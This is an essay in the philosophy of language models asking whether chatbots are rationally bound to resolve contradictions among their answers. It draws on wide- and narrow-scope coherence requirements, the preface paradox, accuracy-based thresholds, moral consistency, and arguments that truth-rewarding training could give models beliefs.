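# Whether language models are rationally required to resolve inconsistencies among their own commitments

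## What it means for a language model's commitments to be inconsistent

A set of claims is inconsistent when they cannot all be true. Most philosophers hold that a person who finds that her own beliefs are inconsistent is under rational pressure to give up at least one of them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also produce inconsistent claims, but it is not obvious whether the models are under the same pressure, or whether the idea of such pressure even makes sense for them.

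Suppose someone accepts these three claims:

1. All mammals have hair.
2. Whales are mammals.
3. Whales have no hair.

Any two of the claims that all mammals have hair, that whales are mammals, and that whales have no hair can be true together. If whales have hair, the first two can both be true. If whales are fish, all mammals can have hair even though whales have none. If a few mammals are hairless, whales can be mammals without hair. But all three claims can't be true together. Logic alone shows that at least one is false, though finding out which requires knowledge of zoology.

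Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and Girotto, in *How We Detect Logical Inconsistencies*, also define propositions as consistent when some possible situation would make all of them true. They give an example of an inconsistent set with the same structure and higher stakes: if a nuclear reactor is intact, it is safe; if it is safe, no graphite lies outside it; the reactor is intact; and some graphite lies outside it. At Chernobyl, the engineers did not believe that the reactor had blown apart, even though firemen showed them pieces of graphite that they had found.

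### The three questions put to a language model

A user might ask a chatbot, in one conversation, whether all mammals have hair, whether whales are mammals and whether whales have hair, and get the answers yes, yes and no. Anyone reading the conversation can see that these answers conflict. If the user instead asks each question in a separate conversation and gets the same answers, the claims still conflict, but it is harder to say whether anything has gone wrong, because of how a language model produces an answer.

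A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the system generates text by repeatedly adding a token to the sequence and feeding the longer sequence back in. It can always pick the most likely token, or it can sample, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. With sampling, the same question may get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likely tokens.

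A language model bases its output on its context, which consists of the user's question, the earlier part of the conversation and the model's own earlier output. In the single conversation, the context for the question about hair includes the two answers already given, while in a fresh conversation it contains little besides the question. The probability of "no" may therefore differ between the two cases, and a model that produces "no" in a fresh conversation might well have produced "yes" if the other two answers had been in its context.

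Whether a model's answers are inconsistent can depend on how they are sampled. Suppose that, in fresh conversations, a model answers "yes" with probability 0.95 when asked whether all mammals have hair, "yes" with probability 0.98 when asked whether whales are mammals, and "no" with probability 0.6 when asked whether whales have hair. Three separate conversations, one for each question, will then give the inconsistent set of answers about 56 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.6) and three consistent yeses about 37 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.4). If the system always picks the most likely token, it gives the inconsistent set every time, even though the model itself is unchanged. A user who has seen one set of answers has seen only one of the possible draws, and it is unclear which of them, if any, should count as the model's view.

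Small changes of wording make it even harder to tell what a model is committed to. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) describes a test of BERT, an early language model, on simple classification questions in the singular and in the plural. BERT's most likely answers were that whales are mammals but that a whale is a fish. The two wordings produced different answers 35.5 per cent of the time, and BERT was right on 77.4 per cent of the plural questions but 54.8 per cent of the singular ones. BERT is now outdated and its scores are no guide to current chatbots, but the problem of interpretation remains. One can read such results as a sign of two conflicting beliefs about whales, or of no belief about whales at all.

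Human answers call for some of the same caution. Sommer and Lombrozo, who put the whale questions to people in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, also asked about ducks. Someone may answer that all ducks lay eggs and then that male ducks do not, because she first took "all ducks" to mean the species of duck and only later thought of individual birds. Her inconsistent answers don't show that her beliefs are inconsistent. With a chatbot, too, we have to check whether the question meant the same thing each time.

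The same network, with the same numerical weights, produced the answers in all three conversations, so they still should not be treated like answers from three strangers. Training sets these weights. In pre-training, developers adjust them so that the model predicts the next token well across a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. The resulting model can continue a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations, and usually on human rankings of its answers, to favour helpful and honest ones. Whatever the model has learned about whales is available in every conversation, even if a particular question fails to bring it out.

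Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text becomes part of the context. A model asked only whether whales have hair may first write "whales are mammals" and "all mammals have hair", and then answer "yes". The reasoning then brings together claims that the user asked about separately. However, it is not a dependable record of how the model reached its answer. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of such reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct.

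### Beliefs, credences and commitments

Rationality concerns the attitudes that an agent takes towards claims, and the most familiar of these is belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally use "belief" for the attitude we have whenever we take something to be the case. It need not involve any reflection. Nearly everyone believes that they have a head, but hardly anyone is thinking about it. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) add that a belief represents the world and is defective if what it represents is false, which separates it from other ways of representing the world. If I imagine that I am the head chef of a French restaurant, my imagining is not defective just because it is false, but a belief with the same content would be.

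A credence is the strength of a belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is different from the probabilities inside a language model, which are assigned to possible next pieces of text.

Credences can also be inconsistent. At most two of the three whale claims can be true. If someone's credences obey the laws of probability, their sum is the number of true claims she should expect, so it cannot exceed 2. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in each claim breaks those laws, because her credences add up to 2.7. Credences of 0.6 in each add up to 1.8, which is allowed, even though a person with those credences thinks each claim is more likely true than false.

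A commitment is a claim or value that an agent has taken on and can be asked to defend, whether or not she believes it. A press officer who announces that a drug is safe has to answer for that statement even if she privately doubts it. The philosopher Robert Brandom built a theory of assertion on this idea in his book *Making It Explicit*. Skovgaard Olsen's *Logical Omniscience and Acknowledged vs. Consequential Commitments* describes the theory as one in which people in a conversation keep score on one another, tracking which claims each speaker is committed to and which she is entitled to. A speaker is committed to a claim if she owes a defence of it when someone raises a proper challenge. She is entitled to it, roughly, if she has met the challenges or the claim needs no defence.

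Brandom distinguishes acknowledged commitments, which a speaker is disposed to avow, from consequential commitments, which follow from what she has avowed, whether or not she has noticed. Anyone who asserts that Pittsburgh is west of Philadelphia is also committed to the claim that Philadelphia is east of Pittsburgh. Brandom's cases depend on the meaning of words like "west", and Skovgaard Olsen extends the idea to strictly logical consequences. A person who avows that all mammals have hair and that whales are mammals is therefore committed to the claim that whales have hair, even if she has never thought about it. If she then says that whales have no hair, she acknowledges a commitment that is inconsistent with one she already had.

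She can be committed to the claim that whales have hair without having believed it all along. In an example from Williams's *Commitment issues in the naive theory of belief*, Beth admits, one after another, facts that together leave only the butler as the murderer, but she maintains his innocence until Ada shows her what those facts imply. Until then Beth does not believe that the butler did it, although her admissions imply that he did. The word "commitment" preserves this distinction, which the word "belief" blurs.

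Brandom compares incompatible commitments to promising to be in two places at once. Both obligations are real, but the speaker cannot honour both. The whale believer's listeners should stop treating her as entitled to the conflicting claims, so that nobody can repeat "whales have no hair" on her authority until she has resolved the conflict. It would be silly to hold her to the claim that the moon is made of cheese, even though every claim follows from a contradiction in classical logic. Skovgaard Olsen cares less about whether speakers manage to be consistent than about whether they accept a challenge when someone shows them an inconsistency. Speakers who accept it recognise that the norm binds them, even where they could not have complied with it without help.

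This approach starts from public assertions, so it seems easier to apply to chatbots than an approach based on belief. But an obligation exists only if someone has it, and the text a chatbot produces does not establish that anyone does.

### What kind of failing inconsistency is

Philosophers call the fault in the whale believer's position a failure of structural rationality, which requires attitudes that fit together. The fault doesn't depend on how much she knows about whales. Substantive rationality requires attitudes that respond correctly to reasons and evidence, and a person can have one kind of rationality without the other. For example, a man who thinks that whales are hairless fish and that all mammals have hair is consistent, but he has ignored a great deal of evidence.

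The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) describes several marks of structural irrationality. It typically lies in a combination of attitudes rather than in any one of them, and observers can detect it without agreeing on which attitude is at fault. Suppose Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should drop, and someone with no politics will have no opinion, but all three can see that he should not hold both. They don't need to know his circumstances or his evidence, and to some degree they can ignore what the beliefs are about. A coherence requirement is a rational requirement of this sort, on how an agent's attitudes fit together whatever the evidence for each.

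### Whether the requirement applies, whether a model meets it, and whether anyone wants it to

A toaster has no consistent beliefs, but it is arational rather than irrational, because rational requirements do not apply to it. A person who contradicts himself is irrational, because the requirements do apply to him and he fails to meet them. Hofweber and colleagues use this contrast to separate the question of whether rational requirements apply to language models from the question of how well the models meet them. In their view, whether the requirements apply depends on how developers have trained the model.

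Counting a model's contradictions cannot settle whether it is rationally required to resolve them. A model might contradict itself often because it is an irrational agent, or because it is an arational machine that reproduces the disagreements in its training text. Nor would a lack of contradictions show that the model is rational, since a carefully edited encyclopedia may contain none and is not rational. Measurements of consistency show how well a model meets the requirement only if there is some other reason to think the requirement applies.

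People may also want a model to be consistent for practical reasons. A hospital would want its chatbot to give the same answer about a dose whichever nurse asks, even if the chatbot, like a thermometer, could be neither rational nor irrational. Someone practising for a debate, by contrast, may want the same chatbot to argue both sides. Hofweber and colleagues note that some writers use "rational" only as a term of approval for a system that does what it is supposed to do. A dependable chatbot is rational by definition in that sense, but this doesn't show whether it has states that ought to fit together.

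If the requirement does apply, it applies because of what the agent is like and how she is placed. Before blaming someone for holding the three whale claims, one would want to know several things about her, and the same things about a language model:

- She must have beliefs or commitments, and not merely have uttered three sentences.
- The three claims must all be hers. An actor who plays a zoologist on Monday and a sailor on Tuesday has not contradicted himself.
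- She must be in a position to notice the conflict.
- Her premises may need warrant, which is whatever makes it proper to rely on a claim, such as evidence or a reliable source. This condition is open to doubt, because observers can recognise structural irrationality without looking at anyone's evidence.
- She must be competent at the reasoning involved. Competence is a standing ability to get things right over a range of conditions, and one correct inference on a good day does not establish it.
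- She must be able to revise, so that when she gives up one of the claims it stays given up the next time somebody asks about whales.

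## What the requirement to be consistent demands, and when it gives way

Someone who holds all three whale claims ought to change something, but philosophers disagree about exactly what rationality requires. They have stated the requirement in two ways, which differ in what a person or chatbot must do after answering "yes" to the first two questions.

### Wide and narrow scope

A wide-scope requirement forbids a combination of attitudes. In the whale case, it forbids believing all three claims together, so the believer can comply by giving up any one of them. A narrow-scope requirement takes some of her attitudes as given and requires her to have or lack another. If she believes that all mammals have hair and that whales are mammals, it requires her not to believe that whales have no hair, so she can comply only by giving up that last belief.

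Write B1, B2 and B3 for believing each of the claims, and R(…) for "rationality requires that …". The two versions are then:

- Wide scope: R(not all of B1, B2 and B3)
- Narrow scope: if B1 and B2, then R(not B3)

She believes the first two claims, so the narrow version implies that rationality requires her not to believe the third. This follows by modus ponens, the rule that leads from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". The wide version doesn't imply this unless we add the principle that whenever rationality requires "if p then q", and p is true, rationality requires q. Most philosophers reject this principle.

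The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ali, who believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. On a narrow-scope view, rationality requires Ali to believe that he can fly. If people also have reason to do what rationality requires, Ali gains a reason to believe that he can fly just by holding two silly beliefs. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. John Broome points out that because every claim entails itself, any belief would supply a reason for itself. On a wide-scope view, Ali may instead stop believing that he is Superman.

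Inconsistent beliefs raise a further difficulty for the narrow version. Any two of the whale claims rule out the third, so there is no logical reason to drop the claim about whales' hair rather than one of the others. If the narrow requirement holds for one pair of claims, it should hold for every pair. Someone who believes all three would then have to give up all three, although giving up one would remove the inconsistency.

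Defenders of narrow scope, such as Niko Kolodny and Mark Schroeder, reply that the direction of reasoning matters. A person who believes that all mammals have hair and that whales are mammals can sensibly conclude that whales have hair. It would be odd for her to stop believing that whales are mammals just because she had not yet formed a view about their hair, but either change would satisfy the wide-scope requirement equally well. Wide-scope theorists answer that separate rules govern which attitudes we may base on which others. The complaint also has little force in the earlier whale example, because the person there already believes that whales have no hair, which is a good reason to doubt that all mammals do.

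The requirement also has to specify a time. Suppose it forbids believing the first two claims on Monday and the third on Tuesday. Someone who believed the first two on Monday can't change that on Tuesday, so she can comply only by not believing the third. She no longer has the choice of which belief to give up, which the wide-scope version was meant to allow. A chatbot that has answered "yes" and "yes" earlier in a conversation is in a similar position, because those answers stay in the record. If the requirement covered those answers, the model would have to build on any early mistake. If it covers only the model's current commitments, the model can answer that whales have no hair and withdraw one of the earlier answers. For inconsistent beliefs, then, the wide-scope version, applied to what an agent believes at one time, seems the better statement of the requirement. It doesn't settle which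 belief should go, because that depends on the evidence for each.

### From logic to belief

Even in its wide-scope form, the requirement is not a law of logic. Harman argued in *Logic and Reasoning* (1984) that logic is a theory of what follows from what, not of what anyone should believe. Reasoning, in his view, is a procedure for changing one's beliefs, and it removes beliefs as well as adding them. Modus ponens has no exceptions, but a rule telling people to believe whatever follows from their beliefs would have many. For example, the whale believer may see that her first two claims imply that whales have hair and respond by dropping one of them. Nor should she try to believe everything her beliefs imply. "Whales are mammals" implies that whales are mammals or the moon is made of cheese, along with endlessly many similar consequences, and filling her limited memory with them would be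 a waste. Harman's *Change in View* (1986) accordingly contains only the modest principle that one can have a reason to believe the immediate consequences of one's beliefs.

Logic may bear on belief only through the rule "avoid inconsistency", and Harman thought that even this rule has exceptions. A person who discovers an inconsistency may see no easy way to remove it, or may have to give up a great deal that she has good reason to keep. She may then do best to tolerate the contradiction for a while and isolate it from the rest of her thinking. Harman thought most people should treat logical paradoxes this way. He also doubted that the rule has much to do with logic in particular, since people also should not go on believing things they know to be jointly impossible for chemical or geological reasons. In *Notes on Practical Reasoning* (2011), Harman still argued that any principle linking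 consistency to belief goes beyond logic, and that plausible ones are hard to find.

John MacFarlane took up this challenge in an unpublished paper of 2004. He looked for what philosophers now call bridge principles, which have a fact about logical consequence on one side and a norm for belief on the other. They differ in their strength and in their scope. Applied to a person who believes that all mammals have hair and that whales are mammals, three of the candidates come out as follows:

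- She ought to believe that whales have hair.
- She ought not to combine those two beliefs with disbelief that whales have hair.
- She has a reason, which other considerations may outweigh, to believe that whales have hair if she keeps those two beliefs.

The demand that she believe whales have hair is narrow in scope and runs into Ali's problem. The ban on the combination avoids that problem, and it doesn't clutter people's minds, because they can satisfy it without forming any view about hair. MacFarlane favoured both this ban and the weaker claim about reasons. Together they answer most of Harman's points, but the ban makes no exception for someone who can't find a good way out of a contradiction.

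According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic*, Hartry Field thinks that part of the role of the concept of validity is to constrain belief: anyone who accepts an argument as valid ought not to believe its premises without believing its conclusion. One difficulty is that the same norm seems to apply outside logic. A person who believes that a ball is red ought not to deny that it is coloured, although no rule of formal logic connects the two claims. This matters for a theory of validity, but much less for whether language models are rationally required to resolve their inconsistencies, because a chatbot that calls a ball red and colourless has the same problem as one that breaks a rule of logic.

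### Whether consistency matters for its own sake

Even if one of these bridge principles is correct, we can still ask what is wrong with having inconsistent beliefs, apart from at least one of them being false. Philosophers disagree about whether coherence requirements are independent of the duty to follow one's evidence.

John Broome and Alex Worsnip think that the requirement to be consistent is independent of what a person has reason to do or believe. Broome argues that a person's rationality depends only on what is in her mind. In his example, Lois is about to eat fish that, unknown to her, contains salmonella. She has a decisive reason not to eat it, but she isn't irrational if she does, so Broome concludes that rationality cannot consist in responding to reasons. His opponents reply that only the reasons available from a person's evidence count, and Lois has no evidence of the salmonella.

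Worsnip accepts two kinds of rationality, structural and substantive, and reduces neither to the other. He also proposes that what incoherent attitudes have in common is that people find them hard to sustain once fully aware of them. If someone clearly sees that two of her apparent beliefs contradict each other and has no tendency to revise either, it is doubtful that she really holds both. This account is hard to apply to people who accept some contradictions because they reject classical logic. But if it is roughly right, and a language model shows no tendency to revise when a contradiction is in plain view, we have some reason to doubt that it had the beliefs in the first place.

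Kolodny and Benjamin Kiesewetter regard the supposed requirements as by-products. Kiesewetter argues that a combination of attitudes is structurally irrational when at least one of them is bound to lack adequate support, whatever the person's situation. Evidence can never sufficiently support both a claim and its negation, so anyone who believes both has misjudged her evidence somewhere. On this view, her incoherence is not a further mistake. Kolodny adds that people form beliefs because the evidence seems to support them, not because the beliefs would fit well with others, and that pursuing fit for its own sake seems like a fetish.

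The hardest cases for the by-product view are those in which each attitude is acceptable but the combination is not. Suppose the evidence allows a credence of either 0.60 or 0.61 in a claim, and so either 0.40 or 0.39 in its negation. Someone with 0.61 in the claim and 0.40 in its negation has two permissible credences, but they add up to 1.01, and the laws of probability require them to add up to 1. Defenders can reply that evidence never permits such a choice, or that it supports a range of credences rather than an exact number. Those who think that coherence requirements are independent must also explain why anyone should comply with them. Some have suggested that we need coherence to govern ourselves or to be intelligible to other people. Critics answer that a slightly incoherent person can manage both, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no proposal has clearly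 survived the objections.

The two sides disagree about an agent who repairs a contradiction badly. Suppose the whale believer has read in several good zoology books that whales are mammals and have a little hair. She notices her inconsistency and removes it by deciding that whales are fish. For Broome and Worsnip, she now meets the requirement of consistency but fails a different one. Kolodny and Kiesewetter have no reason to think she has improved, since she has kept her badly supported belief and dropped a well-supported one. Training a model only to stop contradicting itself might produce the same result on a large scale. If the model has beliefs, Broome and Worsnip could count this as one kind of progress. On the by-product view, it would be progress only to the extent that the model's answers came to match the evidence better.

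### The preface paradox

In 1965 David Makinson described a case in which inconsistent beliefs look reasonable. An author has written a book containing 100 independent claims. She has checked each one carefully and has a credence of 0.99 in it, so it seems rational for her to believe them all. The probability that all 100 are true is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the probability that the book contains an error is about 0.63. She therefore writes in the preface that the book contains an error. She knows that this statement and her 100 claims cannot all be true.

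Credences of 0.99 in each claim and 0.63 in the existence of an error obey the laws of probability, so the conflict arises only when we move from credences to plain belief. The Lockean thesis, a popular way of connecting the two, holds that it is rational to believe a claim when one's credence in it is above some threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the author should believe all 100 claims and the preface too. A threshold of 0.9 would rule out believing the preface for this book, but not for a book of 230 such claims, where the probability of an error just exceeds 0.9. Any threshold short of certainty leads to the same inconsistency in a long enough book.

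Lissia and Sprenger (2024), in *The Epistemic and the Deontic Preface Paradox*, present the case as a clash between three attractive principles. The first is that we should believe what our evidence supports strongly enough. The second is that if we rationally believe two claims, we rationally believe their conjunction. The third is that nobody can rationally believe a contradiction. The author's evidence supports each claim and the preface, so she reaches a contradiction by conjoining her beliefs one at a time. Many philosophers, including Henry Kyburg, Richard Foley and David Christensen, reject the second principle. They point out that small risks of error add up, so a conjunction of many probable claims may be very improbable.

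Giving up conjunctions isn't enough, however, because Lissia and Sprenger show that the paradox returns if rational beliefs obey modus ponens. Suppose a book makes three claims, A, B and C, and its preface states that at least one of them is false. The preface is logically equivalent to "if C is true, then A or B is false". The author believes C, so she should believe that A or B is false. That is equivalent to "if B is true, then A is false", and she believes B, so she should believe that A is false, even though A is one of the claims in her book. She reaches this contradiction without joining any two beliefs into a conjunction. To keep both the book and the preface, she must be careful about drawing even ordinary inferences from her beliefs.

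Chatbot makers often display a notice that the system can make mistakes, and over a few hundred answers it almost certainly will. If the answers express beliefs, the notice plays the same role as this author's preface, which acknowledges that there are errors somewhere in the book.

### Littlejohn's letters

Littlejohn (2024), in *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?*, defends rational inconsistency without assuming that belief is just high credence, an assumption the paradox might seem to depend on. He focuses on the beliefs that make it reasonable to grieve or to blame someone. Suppose Aunt Agnes writes that she saw Uncle Vic attack a prison guard. You may reasonably believe her and blame Vic. Now suppose you know only that Vic was one of the prisoners in the yard and that all but one of them joined the attack. If the yard was crowded enough, you should be more confident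 of Vic's guilt than the letter would make you, but blaming him would still be unreasonable. Littlejohn concludes that the kind of belief involved in blame requires something other than a high probability.

He then imagines 100 letters from trusted relatives, each reporting a different death. You have a credence of 0.95 in each report, and the reports are independent. Unless we are sceptics about testimony, you may believe every letter and grieve for each person. But you should expect about five letters to be wrong, and the chance that all 100 are right is about 0.6 per cent.

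Next, a reliable source tells you that exactly one of the letters is mistaken, but not which. If you believe the source and still believe all the letters, you knowingly hold inconsistent beliefs. But your evidence for each letter has improved. The expected number of errors has fallen from five to one, and your credence in each report can rise from 0.95 to 0.99. A strict consistency requirement would therefore have let you believe all the letters before the correction but would forbid it now that you have better evidence for each one. Littlejohn finds this implausible. The ways of avoiding the inconsistency are also unattractive. Rejecting the source's correction would be dogmatic, disbelieving a few letters at random would be arbitrary, and disbelieving all of them would be an overreaction to a single error.

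Martin Smith, who defends strict consistency, explains why letters differ from statistics as evidence. Testimony supports a belief because, if it were false, something unusual would have to explain that, such as a lie or a mix-up. No special explanation would be needed if a prisoner turned out to be the one who stood aside. On this account, the claims that someone's evidence supports are all true in the most normal situations that fit the evidence, so they are consistent with one another. Testimony that one letter is wrong supports the outright belief that there is an error, while a statistical expectation of five errors does not. Once there is such testimony, the evidence can no longer support the claims in all the letters.

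Smith also offers a legal analogy in which looters carry televisions out of a shop, and 99 of the 100 people seen with one are thieves. The remaining person paid, but nobody knows who that is. Smith says that convicting all 100 would be "tantamount to deliberately convicting an innocent person", and he thinks that believing every claim in a set known to contain a falsehood is similarly wrong. Littlejohn replies that knowing that someone in the group is innocent differs from knowing that a particular person is. He thinks we should assess beliefs one at a time. Information about the whole set matters only if it changes the probability that a given belief is sound, and here it raises that probability.

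Not everyone will accept this last step, because those who believe in coherence requirements hold that a combination of beliefs can be faulty even when each belief looks fine. Littlejohn denies this when he assesses beliefs one at a time. But his comparison between the two stages of the story doesn't depend on that denial, and it is harder to answer. Smith's account permits belief at the first stage but not at the second, even though anyone who cares about being right would prefer to be at the second.

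### How much inconsistency a concern for accuracy allows

If some inconsistent beliefs are rational, we need a weaker requirement that still rules out the irrational ones. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson proposed one in 2015, based on accuracy. A set of beliefs fails their test if some other set of judgements about the same claims would be at least as accurate in every possible situation and more accurate in at least one. Every consistent set passes, because all its beliefs are true in some possible situation. Some inconsistent sets also pass.

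Easwaran's later paper, "Dr. Truthlove" (2016), includes the option of suspending judgement. Suppose a true belief earns one point, a false belief loses w points, and suspending judgement earns nothing. At a credence of c, believing a claim has an expected score of c − (1 − c)w, which is positive when c is greater than w/(1 + w). Someone who wants the best expected score should therefore believe exactly what the Lockean thesis recommends, with w/(1 + w) as the threshold. If a false belief loses three points, the threshold is 0.75.

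At best, two of the three whale claims are true and one is false, which gives a score of 2 − w. If w is 3, the believer loses at least one point whatever the facts about whales, and she would have done better to suspend judgement on all three claims. The writer who believes her 100 claims and her preface has 101 beliefs. At best, 100 are true and one is false, which gives a score of 97. She has no guaranteed way to do better, so she passes the test.

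The same sum works for any number n of claims that are jointly inconsistent but would be consistent if any one were removed. Believing all of them passes if the threshold is below (n − 1)/n and fails if it is above:

| Number of jointly inconsistent claims | Inconsistency fails the test if the threshold is above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 101 | 0.99 |

The preface paradox is therefore a poor excuse for most of the contradictions people notice in chatbots. A model or person that asserts both a claim and its negation fails at any threshold above one half. Three conflicting answers about whales fail at any fairly demanding threshold. The paradox does make it tolerable for hundreds of well-supported answers to contain an error somewhere, when nobody can say where.

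Those who want strict consistency even in the large cases also argue that beliefs are meant to serve as premises. A detective who has established ten facts wants to put them together and name the culprit. If she may not combine her beliefs, or apply modus ponens to them, without first checking how the risks of error add up, she might as well work with credences alone. Worse, anyone caught in a contradiction could dismiss it by saying that she had always expected one of her beliefs to be false. Lissia and Sprenger respond by restricting the rules of inference so that they hold for ordinary reasoning but fail in cases like the preface.

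MacFarlane keeps the ban on inconsistency and accepts that the author in the preface paradox faces a real conflict between fitting her beliefs together and following her evidence. Worsnip defends independent coherence requirements but thinks her beliefs are not even structurally irrational. So one can believe that coherence matters for its own sake and still accept that the author's evidence supports her inconsistent beliefs.

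The preface case is a bigger problem for commitments than for beliefs. On the version of Brandom's theory that extends consequential commitments to logical consequences, an author who asserts 100 claims is committed to their conjunction, however improbable it is. Asserting the preface also commits her to the negation of that conjunction. She could make the book and its preface consistent by presenting the preface as a statement of probability, or by presenting each claim as very likely true. A chatbot can also say how confident it is, which removes much of the difficulty.

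### Consistency among values

Commitments include values as well as factual claims, and the case for consistency is less clear for values. In *Position: Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues oppose the common assumption that language models should be morally consistent. They distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that inconsistency of each kind is sometimes both justified and desirable. They propose treating consistency as a defeasible norm, which a model may depart from when recognisable moral or contextual reasons justify doing so and the model makes those reasons transparent. They also argue that benchmarks that treat moral consistency as an unqualified good are misguided and may do harm.

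A model might advise one user to tell her dying father his prognosis and advise another user not to tell his. If the first father has asked for the truth and the second has asked to be spared it, the difference is easy to defend, though a benchmark that compared only the verdicts would record a fault. But if the two cases differ only in how the users worded their questions, or if the model sampled a different answer, no moral reason supports the difference and the proposed norm does not permit it.

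The defensible pair of answers is consistent in the strict sense, however, because "tell patients who want to know" and "do not tell patients who have asked not to know" can both be correct. Cases like this show that moral rules need exceptions, and a strict requirement of consistency allows any number of them. The proposal conflicts with that requirement only if it lets a model give opposite answers about the same case, or hold principles that cannot all be right even when their exceptions are stated.

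The demand for transparent reasons also needs a safeguard, because language models can write a plausible justification for nearly any verdict, including one they reached in some other way. We can test whether a stated reason made the difference by changing the feature it cites in other cases and checking whether the verdict changes too. This is a test of consistency, so even a defeasible norm relies on models applying their reasons consistently.

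A deeper doubt is whether the truths about what to value fit together at all. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz 2025) starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that true things are connected in a "relatively simple web". If so, a model could use the truths it has learned to fill gaps and correct errors in its training text. The truths in such a web would be consistent, meaning that they do not contradict one another. They would also be coherent in Queloz's sense, meaning that they support one another, so that some can be inferred from others.

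Queloz illustrates the second property with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A three-by-three grid contains exactly one cross, which is not in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row. Someone who has forgotten that the cross is not in the right-hand column can work it out from these other facts. Facts about geography behave in the same way. Queloz argues that truths about values may not, drawing on value pluralists, who hold that there are many distinct values and that they can conflict. We may learn little about how much loyalty matters from knowing how much honesty does. So far as this is right, a model cannot rely on the structure of moral truth to correct what it has learned, and people have to do more of their practical deliberation themselves.

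How much this weakens the requirement depends on which property is missing. If moral truths are consistent but do not support one another, one of two contradictory moral commitments must still be wrong, though the model has less help in finding out which. Consistency could force a model to give up a correct commitment only if moral truths are themselves inconsistent. Pluralists sometimes suggest that they are, but conflicts between values don't establish this. A person can believe that honesty and kindness both matter without contradicting herself, even if she sometimes has to sacrifice one for the other.

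Lissia and Sprenger describe a case that comes closer to a genuine inconsistency. Laura is a historian whose perfectionism is making her ill. Her reliable therapist advises her to leave one deliberate mistake in her new book, and all things considered, she ought to do so. But every claim in the book is important, and for each one she ought to report it correctly. She cannot do everything she ought to do. The case has the same structure as the preface paradox, with obligations in place of beliefs, and one can again deny that separate obligations always combine into a single one.

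The parallel ends when Laura has to act. An author can believe both her claims and her preface for years, but Laura must send her publisher a manuscript that either contains a deliberate mistake or does not. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice also has to choose, and opposite recommendations about the same decision don't help her. Consistency across users matters too. If a model recommends a longer sentence for one of two defendants whose cases differ only in their names, the mismatch may be the only sign of prejudice.

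## Whether language models have beliefs or commitments that can be held to consistency

A requirement that forbids a combination of beliefs can bind a language model only if the model has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think it is too quick to infer beliefs from apparent knowledge, such as a chatbot's reliably naming Paris as the capital of France, even though anyone who knows something also believes it. People learn about the world from dictionaries, and they can tell from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, but neither a dictionary nor snow knows anything. A model might carry information in the same way.

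### The argument from training

Hofweber and colleagues start instead by granting that some of a model's internal states represent the world, which is itself controversial, and ask what those states are for. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An internal state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness, so that being false is enough to make it defective.
2. Pre-training adjusts a model's states so that they help to predict how text continues. Their standard of correctness is fit with the training text.
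3. A model that has had only pre-training therefore has no beliefs. Its task doesn't call for consistency either, because the text it has to fit contradicts itself.
4. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give the states another function, which is to represent the world truly.
5. States with this function can be beliefs. Inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true, so the requirement of consistency applies to them.

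Hofweber and colleagues accept that a model might build an accurate picture of the world during pre-training, since such a picture would help it to predict text. But if a simpler and less accurate picture predicted the text better, pre-training would favour that one. Judged only by prediction, a picture in which whales are fish would not be defective if it helped to predict a large collection of old sea stories. People differ in that their evidence, even when it points in conflicting directions, is about one world, which contains no contradictions.

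The usual way to reward truthfulness is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict the ratings, then adjust the first model's weights so that its answers score higher. Hofweber and colleagues mention two other ways a model could come to have beliefs. Developers could connect it to a camera, so that its states respond to what is in front of the camera, or they could pre-train it on text they had selected because it was true. Text that was true by accident wouldn't be enough, because the function of a state depends on what it is supposed to do.

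Suppose two companies train identical networks on the same true sentences, one because the sentences are true and the other because they were cheap. By this last point, only the first company's network has a claim to have beliefs, even though both networks have the same weights and give the same answers. Whether the requirement applies would then depend on a model's history as well as its present states. This is in tension with Broome's view that rationality depends only on what is in the mind, though philosophers who explain the content of human thoughts by their evolutionary function accept similar consequences.

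The aim of truth also supports only a limited demand for consistency. Easwaran and Fitelson's accuracy test rules out small sets of conflicting beliefs but allows some large ones, such as those of the author who believes both her book and its preface. Aiming at truth therefore gives a model good reason to avoid holding the three whale claims together, but not to avoid every inconsistency among thousands of beliefs.

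Where the requirement applies, it covers what the model believes at one time, however it came to believe it. Suppose a developer edits a model's weights so that it believes that whales are fish. If the model also believes that whales are mammals and that no fish are mammals, its beliefs are inconsistent and it falls short of the requirement. This is so even though the model did not reason its way to the new belief, and even though Hofweber and colleagues doubt that norms for updating on evidence yet apply to models.

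### Measuring a model's credence

Hofweber and colleagues want the requirement to cover credences as well, but a model's probabilities concern the next token, not whales. They connect the two by considering how the model would answer a question. Let p be the claim that whales have hair. One could take the model's credence in p to be the probability that it continues "Is it the case that p?" with "yes". This would usually be too low, because the model might also agree by answering "sure" or "indeed". They therefore add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting and call the total as(p). The total for "no", "never" and other ways of dissenting is ds(p). A model may also avoid the question, so the two totals need not add up to 1. Its credence is the share of assent among the answers that take a side:

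cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

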